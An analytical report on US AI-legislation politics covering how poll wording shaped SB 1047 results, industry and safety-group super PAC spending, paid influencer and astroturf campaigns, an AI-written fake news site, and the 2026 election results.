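Suppose that 5% of a state's voters read a strong op-ed against a bill, which is a generous guess for any article about AI legislation. Suppose also that it lowers support among those readers by 15 points, in the middle of the range for the libertarian op-eds, and that half of the effect lasts a month. Support in the whole state would then be down by 0.05 × 15 × 0.5, or about 0.4 points, after a month. If 3% of voters also read an equally persuasive reply, the net fall would be about 0.15 points. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of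 about three points, so it could not detect either change. On these assumptions, support would fall by three points only if 40% of voters read the op-ed and none read the reply.

A long campaign could have a larger effect, because people might see its message many times and in several forms. These experiments tested a single exposure, so they can't show whether repetition adds to the effect or soon stops working. A news event can also reach more people than an op-ed and make later arguments more believable, as the Hugging Face story may have done in the focus groups.

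Legislative staff are easier to reach than the public. A committee may have only a few dozen aides working on a bill, and a lobbyist can email an op-ed to all of them in a morning. If most of them read it, an effect half as large as the one on the public could still matter, particularly for aides who have not yet formed a view, though it would be only one influence among many. A realistic hope for one good article about an AI bill is that it moves some undecided readers for a few weeks, perhaps including an aide or two, while statewide opinion barely changes.

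## What do polls about AI bills show, and how does wording change the answer?

Separate polls in 2026 found that about two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI. Results vary far more in polls on particular bills. Within five weeks in 2024, one survey found opposition to SB 1047 leading by 18 points and another found support leading by 66. Few people in either survey are likely to have known the bill, so most were reacting to the pollster's description of it.

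### What Americans said in 2026

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March. In it, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said it had done about the right amount and 8% said too much. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said it had done too little.

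Newer surveys have found similar results. In October, 66% wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, but its figure is within a point of Annenberg's. In the AP-NORC poll of late September, 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans also wanted it to promote innovation.

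None of these questions named a bill. A person might want "more regulation" because of deepfakes or electricity prices and have no opinion on whether frontier developers should publish safety plans. Even Navigator's list of worries groups different concerns together. The most common choice, which 44% put in their top two, combined scams and cyberattacks with dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity.

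Calling a new regulator "bipartisan" may also raise support for it, because few people object to the word. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters told Harvard CAPS/Harris they wanted a "bipartisan" government agency to regulate AI, though no bill can guarantee that an agency will be bipartisan. The two questions measure different things, but when Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, only 33% picked a new federal agency, while 48% picked independent experts.

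### The SB 1047 polls side by side

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both published polls. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a survey by the firm Bold Decision. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) summarises the survey and includes the full questions.

Two of the bill's official sponsors commissioned surveys. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety paid for David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), and Economic Security Project Action paid for YouGov's nationwide *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants politicians to "act aggressively" on AI, published its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) in July. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, helped write the questions for another AIPI survey in September.

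| Poll, 2024 | What respondents read about the bill | For | Against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 18–22 May | Companies must test powerful AI and add safeguards against catastrophe; no costs or objections | 77% | – | – |
| Supporters, 9 July | Safety tests and liability, then arguments from each side | 59% | 20% | +39 |
| Opponents, 9–12 August | A new state agency, fines for small startups, companies leaving California; no mention of safety | 28% | 46% | −18 |
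| Supporters, 11–13 September | Same description as in May, for a national sample | 78% | 12% | +66 |
| Jointly worded, 13–14 September | Main duties, a new state board, then arguments from each side | 62% | 25% | +37 |

The margin is the share in favour minus the share against. David Binder's summary gives no figure for opposition, so its margin can't be calculated. The margins in the opponents' poll and the joint poll each have a sampling error of roughly five or six points, so chance could account for perhaps eight points of the 55-point gap between the two margins.

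One question before they were asked about SB 1047, respondents to the Chamber's poll read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. They then read that the bill would fine "small startup companies" tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that some people expected it to drive companies away. The question about the bill did not mention testing, safety or any harm it was meant to prevent.

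A Chamber spokeswoman told The American Prospect that the language came directly from the bill. She had a point about the fines, since 10% to 30% of the computing cost of a $100 million model is $10 million to $30 million. But the question didn't mention the $100 million threshold, and few people would call a company that spends that much on one model a small startup.

The supporters' description was just as one-sided. It mentioned blackouts, biological weapons and "reasonable safeguards", but left out what the bill would cost and who opposed it. By September the description was also out of date. YouGov's respondents read that the attorney general could hold a company accountable for failing to test or to adopt safeguards, but legislators had by then limited lawsuits to cases where critical harm had happened or was imminent, according to Brookings.

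AIPI's July question included two of the Chamber's main points, that the bill would push companies out of California and would hit small developers hardest, but it attributed them to opponents and also gave the supporters' case. Support still exceeded opposition by 39 points, so mentioning startups or departing companies probably wasn't enough to turn people against the bill. The Chamber's result more likely came from presenting the claim about startups as a fact and omitting the bill's purpose. This is an inference, because nobody randomly assigned respondents to one wording or the other.

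AIPI's wording was also slanted. It described opponents as accusing supporters of "fear mongering", which makes the opponents sound quarrelsome, and it gave no reason why open-source AI might be valuable. In early August, AIPI's *Poll* reported 65% to 25% support for the bill and said that voters rejected Anthropic's amendments. Only 17% agreed with what AIPI described as Anthropic's framework, liability solely after a catastrophe. That description left out Anthropic's request that the state be able to act against imminent catastrophic risks.

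### The jointly worded poll

The September poll was an adversarial collaboration, a study whose design people on opposing sides agree on in advance. Astral Codex Ten presents it as the supporters' reply to the Chamber's survey. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* instead says it was done because critics had objected to earlier polls showing strong support, which would include AIPI's own.

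Ball and AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, described the bill's safety protocols, audits, compliance certificates and new state board, and said that the attorney general could sue. They gave opponents a better argument than AIPI had in July, namely that the bill, by harming open-source AI, could concentrate power in a few companies and even hold back safety research. The argument for supporters was again the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

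The joint question's result, +37, was close to AIPI's earlier +39 and +40, which is good evidence that AIPI's wording had not created the bill's lead. But the joint question referred to "large AI models" without giving the threshold, and the published version put the supporters' argument last, just before people answered, which might have helped their side. Ball also spoke only for himself, and the Chamber had not agreed to the question.

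The lead shrank as the same respondents read more. After they saw further arguments, including that the federal government should handle long-term risks, 54% sided with supporters and 28% with opponents, a lead of 26 points. After they saw who was on each side, the lead was 15 points, 48% to 33%. Between the first question and the one with names, support fell from 68% to 50% among Democrats and from 53% to 47% among Republicans. Democrats may have been reacting to Nancy Pelosi's name on the list of opponents, or to Elon Musk's on the list of supporters. A legislator who saw only the 62% would have overestimated how firm the support was.

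The polls show little sign that the summer's public fight changed how people reacted to the bill. When pollsters used the supporters' description, 77% backed the bill in May and 78% in September. AIPI's margins barely moved between July and September, even though Fei-Fei Li's op-ed and Pelosi's statement came out during that time. The American Prospect mentions one higher figure, 70% support in an AIPI poll in late August. But every pollster described the bill to respondents, so these surveys would have missed any effect on people who knew it only from the news.

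### No way to say "not sure"

Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) took its headline from the second of YouGov's two questions, which asked whether Governor Newsom should sign or reject the bill. Respondents had no "not sure" option, and 80% chose sign while 20% chose reject. When AIPI asked Californians nearly the same question in July with a "not sure" option, 52% wanted Newsom to sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% were not sure.

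Of the 66% of AIPI respondents who gave an opinion, 79% (52 of 66) wanted Newsom to sign, nearly matching the 80% support in the other poll. Most of the gap between 52% and 80% therefore comes from the other poll's lack of an option for unsure respondents.

People who don't know a bill will still answer questions about it. In AIPI's July survey, 38% were not sure whether their representatives should vote for SB 1047. Three questions later, AIPI asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, without a "not sure" option. Nearly everyone chose an answer, including many who had been unsure about the vote, and 60% chose "just right".

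None of the survey's fifteen questions asked if people had heard of SB 1047. The Chamber's pollster asked how much they had heard about AI, and 87% said "a lot" or "some", but that doesn't show they knew about the bill. Opinions that people form during a survey can show how voters might react to a campaign's description, but they are poor evidence of a settled public mandate. *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, called the July result "broad and overwhelming support".

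### Stricter rules or a lead over China?

Opponents of AI bills often argue that Americans care about staying ahead of China. In a June 2026 survey, 43% of adults said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all (Pew Research Center, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026).

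Two months earlier, the polling firm Change Research had surveyed 2,702 registered voters. When made to choose, most preferred stricter rules even if those rules might make America lose its lead, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026).

Both results can be true because Pew asked how much people valued one goal, while Change Research asked which of two goals they would give up. Someone can think American leadership is very important and safety is more important. Even if all of Pew's 43% had chosen the lead over China, the other 57% could still have made a majority for stricter rules. Change Research's March 2025 survey also found majorities for keeping the lead and for slowing China down, so supporters of regulation can't cite its results as evidence that voters don't care about the race. The *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus,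 Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that 70% of respondents considered AI important to the nation's economic growth, and that a majority would put safety before innovation.

A forced-choice question also depends on a premise that respondents may not accept. Only 12% of Pew's respondents thought the United States was ahead of China in AI, while 36% thought China was ahead and 33% weren't sure. Some voters who chose stricter rules may have believed there was no lead to lose, and others may have doubted that rules would slow American companies much. The answers show a general preference but don't measure how much delay voters would accept for a particular bill.

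Some poll questions ask people to choose between two compatible positions. AIPI asked Californians whether the state "should lead on regulating AI" or "should avoid harsh regulations"; 57% chose the first and 16% the second. Someone who wanted California to lead with mild rules would agree with both but could choose only one.

### Washington or the states?

Polls on preemption seem to conflict for a similar reason. In Annenberg's survey, 52% wanted the federal government to lead on AI regulation. The Chamber's respondents preferred federal to state policy by 51% to 25%. But Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 73% of voters wanted both levels of government to regulate AI and 59% opposed the ten-year moratorium on state laws. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's safety online, was fighting the moratorium at the time.

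People can want Washington to lead without wanting Congress to forbid state laws. The first two surveys offered a choice of only one level of government, so many people who would have answered "both" presumably chose the federal government. The joint SB 1047 poll included the possibility that Congress would not act. In that case, 47% wanted California to take the lead, while 34% thought only the federal government should regulate AI.

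In another Common Sense Media question, 70 percent agreed that Congress should not block state rules because doing so could roll back protections for children. Because the question included that reason, it is hard to tell how many people object to preemption and how many simply want to protect children.

### Giving people a briefing first

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation explains unfamiliar policies to the people it polls. For its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults spent about 20 minutes on an online survey in July and August 2025. They first read about AI's benefits and risks, then read a proposal to require developers to have AI programs tested before anyone uses them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. A program that failed would not go into general use.

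Respondents next rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternating order. They then scored the proposal from 0 to 10 for how acceptable it was, and finally said whether they favoured it. On that final question, 79% were in favour and 20% against, with support from 84% of Republicans, 81% of Democrats and 63% of independents. Slightly fewer, about 70%, had scored the proposal above the midpoint, and 15% had called it "just tolerable".

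The ratings of the arguments also illustrate agreement bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a pollster presents. The first argument for testing convinced 83% and the first against it convinced 60%, so at least 43% must have found both convincing, though some of them may have seen merit on each side. A campaign that had asked only about the argument against testing could have reported that 60% of Americans think the government should wait for clear evidence of a problem, even though most of the same people went on to favour tests in advance.

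The word "could" also makes a statement easier to agree with. In a July 2026 survey on a pending Massachusetts bill, at least 82% said that AI without safeguards could create "serious risks" such as large cyberattacks, according to GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026). Someone could agree with that statement and still oppose the bill.

The consultation method measures what people think after a balanced briefing, which may be what a conscientious legislator most wants to know. It doesn't measure voters' existing opinions, because constituents who write to an office or see an advertisement haven't had such a briefing. The message experiments suggest that much of what respondents learned would soon fade. The briefing can also sway answers, and this one compared the tests to those for new drugs, which most people already accept. The proposal concerned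 AI that makes decisions about individuals, so the 79% is only loosely relevant to bills on frontier models.

### Do people vote on it?

About two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, but far fewer considered AI a top priority. When Navigator asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, only 7% included AI in December 2025. The share reached 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the fastest growth of any issue on the list. By comparison, 61% chose inflation and the cost of living in October.

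In the November exit poll, a majority called AI data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That seems to show much greater urgency, but voters could call any number of issues major. According to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), only 3% named AI data centres when NBC asked just before the election for the single most important issue facing the country. The most common answer was the cost of living.

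Reason also reports that opponents of data centres won 39 of 41 local ballot measures, while Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes the Democrats' results to candidates of both parties having turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set them apart. Frontier AI bills have so far depended on candidates rather than single-question ballot measures, and a voter choosing a candidate is also choosing a party and dozens of other positions.

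Asking people directly how a bill would affect their vote is not much help. In AIPI's July 2024 survey, 47% said their state representative's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote, 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for that representative, and 16% said less likely. Toscano and Stone (2026) used a better design in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*. They surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, and randomly varied the party and AI policy of an imaginary candidate. Candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children gained support from both Trump and Harris voters. Random assignment makes the comparison between policies fair, but people were still predicting their own behaviour, and Toscano and Stone advise taking such answers "with a grain of salt".

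Voters who care about AI may not know which party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither could do a good job.

### Reading a poll quoted in a debate

- Who paid for it, and what did they want to happen to the bill?
- What exactly did people read, including in the questions before? A percentage without its wording is close to useless.
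- Does the description match the bill's text on the days of the survey? Check for a missing threshold, purpose or cost.
- Could people say they were not sure? If so, look at how many did, and at the margin as well as the share in favour.
- If they had to choose between two goals, did they have reason to believe that they couldn't have both?
- Were they residents of the state concerned, or a national sample?
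- Did anyone ask them to rank the issue against others, such as the cost of living?

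## How much of the debate is paid for, and what does the money achieve?

Nobody knows what share of the debate over AI safety bills comes from paid campaigns, because only some of the groups behind them have to report what they spend. Super PACs are among those that do, and Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) counts $72.3 million spent on the 2026 elections by super PACs focused on AI. Those that favour stricter rules spent $44.4 million, and those that favour lighter rules spent $27.9 million. There is little evidence that either side's money decided a competitive race or the fate of a bill, though it may have influenced legislators in ways that election results don't reveal.

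### Who pays, and what they have to disclose

Leading the Future, the main industry network, started in August 2025 as a super PAC, a group that may not coordinate its spending with candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* also lists Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, among the network's funders. The network has one super PAC for Democratic races, Think Big, and one for Republican races, American Mission. It wants a single federal AI law in place of state laws.

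Its main rival is Public First, which has a central nonprofit, Public First Action, and a super PAC for each party. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the nonprofit, and Anthropic gave it $40 million in 2026. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, try to make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates. Their funders include AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

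| Vehicle | Examples | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC | Think Big; Jobs and Democracy PAC | Donors, and spending for or against each candidate |
| Advocacy nonprofit | Build American AI; Public First Action | Donors only if someone chooses to name them |
| Paid creator | Lifestyle influencers | Often only that a post is an advertisement |
| Grant-funded group or publication | Center for AI Safety; *Transformer* | Mostly what the funder or the recipient publishes |

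Super PAC filings are detailed enough for anyone to follow the spending in a single race almost week by week. Transformer's public tracker, which is based on these filings, shows, for example, that Think Big spent $79,641 on 27 March 2026 to oppose a congressional candidate in New York.

Spending by nonprofits is much harder to trace. Build American AI, the advocacy arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising in its first months, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. It does not have to name its donors. The $500,000 it received from Leading the Future by the end of 2025 is public only because the super PAC had to report the payment.

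The same gap exists on the other side, where Anthropic is the only publicly named donor to Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending Anthropic's money on elections. Such a condition has limited force, because a large gift for issue campaigns can free other donors' money for elections, and the group doesn't have to name those donors.

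OpenAI's connection to Leading the Future is disputed. The company says it has never funded or directed the network and that its president, Greg Brockman, gave in a personal capacity. But in May 2026 Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, texted a reporter that he had four funders and that "OpenAI is just one of them", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Leading the Future contradicted him. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised on setting up the network, but the company says he has no current role. The evidence supports calling Leading the Future a group that OpenAI's president funds, but not "OpenAI's super PAC".

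Which side spends more depends on what one counts. Supporters of stricter rules lead in super PAC spending on candidates, but that excludes most of the other money. KERA News' *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company spent $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025. Innovation Council Action, a group tied to two of President Trump's advisers, said it would spend at least $100 million, according to ABC News (2026). Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to political causes over the election cycle, mainly to help Republicans. Much of that money was probably unrelated to AI bills.

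Philanthropy pays for a good deal of the safety side's research and advocacy, and for some of the journalism about it. Open Philanthropy, for example, has given grants to the Center for AI Safety. *Transformer* belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit whose donors have included Open Philanthropy. This matters because many figures about AI money come from *Transformer*, though its spending totals come from public filings that anyone can check. Companies fund journalism too. The NPR story that KERA News carried ends with a disclosure that Anthropic supports NPR financially.

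OpenAI has alleged that competitors may be funding some of its critics. The Decoder reported that the accused groups denied ties to Elon Musk or Meta.

### Five thousand dollars a video

In May 2026 *Wired* published Taylor Lorenz's investigation of an influencer campaign that Build American AI had paid for. Lorenz learned of the campaign when SM4, the marketing agency running it, invited her to join. Several other creators confirmed the details. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group that opposes the industry on regulation, quotes long passages from the article in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). The group's own commentary deserves more caution than the passages it quotes.

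The campaign began with lifestyle influencers, who praised American AI in everyday posts. Megan Linke, who posts about family and children's sports, described how AI kept her organised and said it was important to keep building it in the United States. Uche Madson told her 412,000 Instagram followers much the same. Both labelled their posts as advertisements but did not name the advertiser. The Insider's Russian-language article *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* reports that a third influencer, Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million followers, later edited her post to name Build American AI.

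In the second phase, agencies offered creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. In the sample script, the creator has "just learned" that China is trying hard to beat the United States, and worries that China could get her children's personal data and take American jobs. The script ends, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that the agencies suggested delivering these messages while cooking or looking after children, and that some creators refused.

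The script gives no reason why a Chinese lead in AI would put a family's data in Chinese hands. It also doesn't mention a bill, so readers can't check its claims against one. The words "just learned" are the most misleading part, because they present a sponsor's message as something the creator found out for herself.

There seems to be no public evidence that the campaign changed anyone's views. Zhang and Dafoe tested an appeal to stay ahead of China and found no clear effect, but their appeal quoted a national security official rather than someone viewers already followed and liked. Build American AI chose its audience carefully. A briefing document described the first creators as "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" and proposed moving on to left-leaning political commentators, whose followers might distrust an advertisement from a venture capitalist.

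A larger case came to light in November, when Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles about AI over more than a year. The evidence is that their links passed through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks and sign-ups. Most of the posts did not disclose payment, but one disclosure named Build American AI.

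Payment has only been inferred for most of these influencers, and Urban Legend declined to comment. Many of the promoted articles attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", so they don't look like a single industry buying praise for itself. Others defended the sale of Nvidia's chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with Build American AI's warnings about Chinese progress. Only three leaned toward caution about AI.

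### A mailing list called a movement

Astroturfing means presenting an organised or paid campaign as spontaneous support from ordinary people. Build American AI said more than 500,000 people had signed up as "grassroots" advocates. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found from Google's and Meta's records that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people for their contact details. If nearly all the names came through these advertisements, each cost a little over a dollar. The group's leaders later put the number of sign-ups close to a million.

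Advertising for supporters isn't dishonest in itself, and many of the people on the list are presumably real. But the advertisements asked for very little and were vague about the cause. One said that "Congress must act now", which a supporter of strict regulation could have endorsed, while the group's template letter to legislators asked them to "clear away unnecessary regulations". The half a million people on the list entered their details on a page about beating China and keeping jobs at home, so we can't tell from the list how many of them oppose state AI laws.

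A better measure would be how many people on the list later did something that took effort, such as writing their own letter. In the Change.org experiment, far fewer people signed a petition than said they would, so active supporters could be a small fraction of the list.

*Transformer* compares the list to Stand With Crypto, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created. Few Stand With Crypto members became effective organisers, but politicians found it harder to dismiss the industry's demands once they seemed to come from constituents. Public First Action also describes its work in flattering terms, as a fight against "Big Tech", although its only known donor was then worth $380 billion.

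### The reporter who did not exist

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had worked on SB 1047, received an email from a "Michael Chen" asking for comments for a story about an AI bill in Tennessee, to appear on a news site called The Wire by Acutus. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (2026), Tyler Johnston found no trace of such a reporter. Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of the AI industry, so his evidence is worth separating from his inferences.

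His evidence that AI wrote most of the site is strong. A detection program classified 69% of the site's 94 articles as entirely AI-written and another 28% as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's own code, which any visitor could read, included a button for generating a story draft and a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. The site published 42 of the articles while its automated review still marked them as needing revision.

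There is also a weaker link to political consultants. Only four posts on X had ever linked to the site, and Patrick Hynes, who runs a Republican public relations firm called Novus, had written or shared two of them. Novus lists Targeted Victory as a client, a consulting firm whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future. These connections prove little on their own, and Futurism's *Pressing Matter* says they are "not a smoking gun", but Leading the Future then confirmed part of the link in a statement quoted by Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry. The super PAC said that an outside vendor had used the site without its knowledge and that it had ended the vendor's contract.

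A contractor for Leading the Future used an AI-written news site, but nobody has shown that the super PAC ordered or knowingly paid for the articles, although Johnston's headline suggests it did. The Tech Oversight Project goes too far in stating that the super PAC was "behind" the site. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) also overstates the case when it says that almost all the articles served Novus's clients. Johnston estimated that more than a third read like paid advocacy, and only about 15% covered AI.

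Hardly anyone seems to have read the site, which had published nothing new by August. It most directly deceived its interviewees. One Harvard professor wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to have shared his thoughts with a group of "independent journalists".

Some anonymous accounts on X may have done more harm. Lorenz and Johnston traced several to Build American AI, which admitted that an outside vendor ran them. One account mocked people who worry about AI. Another, "John Doomer", posed as one and posted a picture of an assault rifle. That kind of deception makes the other side look violent rather than exaggerating support for the industry's side.

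### Letters from nobody

Constituent mail is an obvious target for the same technology. In a 2020 field experiment, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, sent about 32,000 emails to roughly 7,000 state legislators on subjects such as guns, health and schools. Students wrote some of the letters, and GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, wrote the rest. They assigned the letters at random, so a large difference in replies would have suggested that offices could tell the two kinds apart, or at least found one less worth answering.

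Offices replied to the AI-written letters almost as often as to human-written ones, with a difference of less than two percentage points. Many offices answer everyone with standard text, so a reply doesn't show that a letter changed anyone's view of a policy. The experiment does suggest that staff who weren't looking for AI-written letters seldom spotted them, and models have improved greatly since.

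Legislative staff already discount identical form letters, but a campaign could have a language model word each letter differently at almost no cost. AI safety bills seem especially vulnerable to this because they attract so little mail that twenty letters might get a bill noticed, and anyone with a chatbot can produce that many distinct letters in a few minutes.

No published study seems to show how well offices detect such letters in 2026. Offices could run their mail through the kind of program that Johnston used, but a positive result would not prove much, because a real constituent may have asked a chatbot for help with her own opinion. It would be more useful to check whether senders exist and live in the district, by confirming addresses or phoning a small sample of the people who wrote. Several of the warning signs that Johnston noticed in Michael Chen's email were also unrelated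 to its prose style. The email revealed the story's loaded headline, offered only written questions, and came from a generic address.

### Why hidden payment matters

An argument isn't false just because the person making it is paid or has a hidden interest. Paid staff wrote some of the most careful analysis on both sides of SB 1047.

But people also use a debate to judge how many others hold a view, and hidden payment distorts that judgement even when every statement is true. Suppose a viewer thinks she is 20% more likely to see a given endorsement if an opinion is common than if it is rare. Ten independent endorsements would then multiply the odds that the opinion is common by 1.2¹⁰, or about six. If one sponsor bought all ten at $5,000 each, they are mainly evidence that the sponsor had $50,000 to spend, so the odds should hardly change.

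This is why a label reading only "advertisement" is not enough. A viewer learns from it that someone paid for this video, but not that the same group paid for the one she saw yesterday. A legislator's aide who notices several constituents sharing similar clips could also fail to realize that one group paid for them all.

False accusations of payment also mislead people, by making a common view look rare. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* describes wealthy investors who believe that China is paying local activists to oppose data centres, though they can't directly link the opponents to China. When Jacob Coxon's resignation thread spread in September, some people suspected a coordinated campaign. *Obsolete* answers that no such campaign could have got more than 100 million views on X in a day. This is persuasive about the thread's reach, but a paid campaign can add to attention that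 began without it. Anyone who makes this kind of accusation should have to produce the kind of evidence Johnston and Lorenz looked for, such as a contract, a script, a payment record or an admission.

### The race for New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. In October 2025 he entered the primary for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan that Representative Jerry Nadler was giving up. Leading the Future made him its main target. In an early advertisement, it argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules.

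The industry's opponents then outspent it. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports $19 million spent supporting Bores and $8 million spent opposing him. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives a further breakdown of the spending, and KERA News identifies another of Bores's large backers.

| Spender | Side | Approximate amount |
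|---|---|---|
| Public First network | For Bores | $13 million |
| Other groups that favour AI rules, including one funded by the crypto investor Chris Larsen ($3.3 million) | For Bores | $6 million |
| Leading the Future network | Against Bores | $8 million |
| Super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg | For Micah Lasher | $10 million |

The totals vary depending on which groups a reporter counts. KERA News puts total spending by AI and technology groups at more than $29 million. After his defeat, Bores said that "AI oligarchs" had spent over $10 million on the race, somewhat more than the other reports give. He did not mention the larger sum spent to help him.

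Micah Lasher, also a member of the Assembly, won on 23 June with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, a few thousand votes behind by Calvin's account. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third.

NOTUS counts the result among Leading the Future's first victories in competitive races. A state legislator thinking of writing an AI bill could reasonably notice that the legislator who wrote New York's law faced $8 million in attacks and lost.

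Calvin drew the opposite lesson in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. He noted that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks began, and credited the backlash for Bores' near-victory. Bores did become far better known, but he had only just entered the race then, and few new candidates poll well at first. He also had $19 million of advertising supporting him, which may have helped him more than any backlash did.

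AI money may also have made little difference. Observers expected Lasher to win. He had worked for Nadler and was endorsed by Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and Bloomberg. The two sides' AI spending could have partly cancelled out, with nothing to offset Bloomberg's $10 million.

The race revealed very little about voters' views on AI regulation, because Lasher, who won, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause on building data centres. A voter who wanted strict AI rules could choose him without compromising. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies that he wouldn't be taking his "cues from either of you". Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act around this time, despite having spent millions against Bores, the act's author. The network got the result it wanted if its aim was to punish Bores, but not if it was to keep a supporter of AI rules out of the seat.

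Final results can't distinguish between these explanations. Frequent polls before and after each burst of advertising would help, particularly if some voters had seen the attacks and similar voters had not.

### The November results

Both networks spent most heavily in the primaries. Sledge counts $50.7 million in primary spending, including $21.3 million on Bores alone. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. That explanation is plausible, but a single-issue group may also prefer primaries because it can influence who holds a safe seat without opposing a party.

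Late in the campaign, Leading the Future's allies spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Gage notes that federal filings showed only $3.2 million by 6 November. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, and that Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

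Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, similarly wrote that the industry's groups fell flat while safety groups "won big". That is true of the totals, but a candidate's party explains the results better than which side of the AI debate paid for the advertisements. Gage lists these results for the candidates that each network backed in notable races:

| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
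|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |
| Leading the Future | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network backed them. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so most of these candidates might have had the same result without any AI money. The table leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats, which are even weaker evidence of its influence because those candidates would almost certainly have won anyway.

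All ten candidates that Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together or both opposed in the general election lost, so the two groups could claim the best record. Gage warns against reading much into this, because most of the ten were Republicans running in a Democratic wave.

Many of the advertisements never mentioned AI, which makes the results even harder to interpret. The crypto industry's super PAC, on which Leading the Future is modelled, did the same, attacking candidates on whatever subject would hurt them most. A group can defeat a candidate this way without changing voters' minds about regulation, and other politicians will still know who paid for the advertisements.

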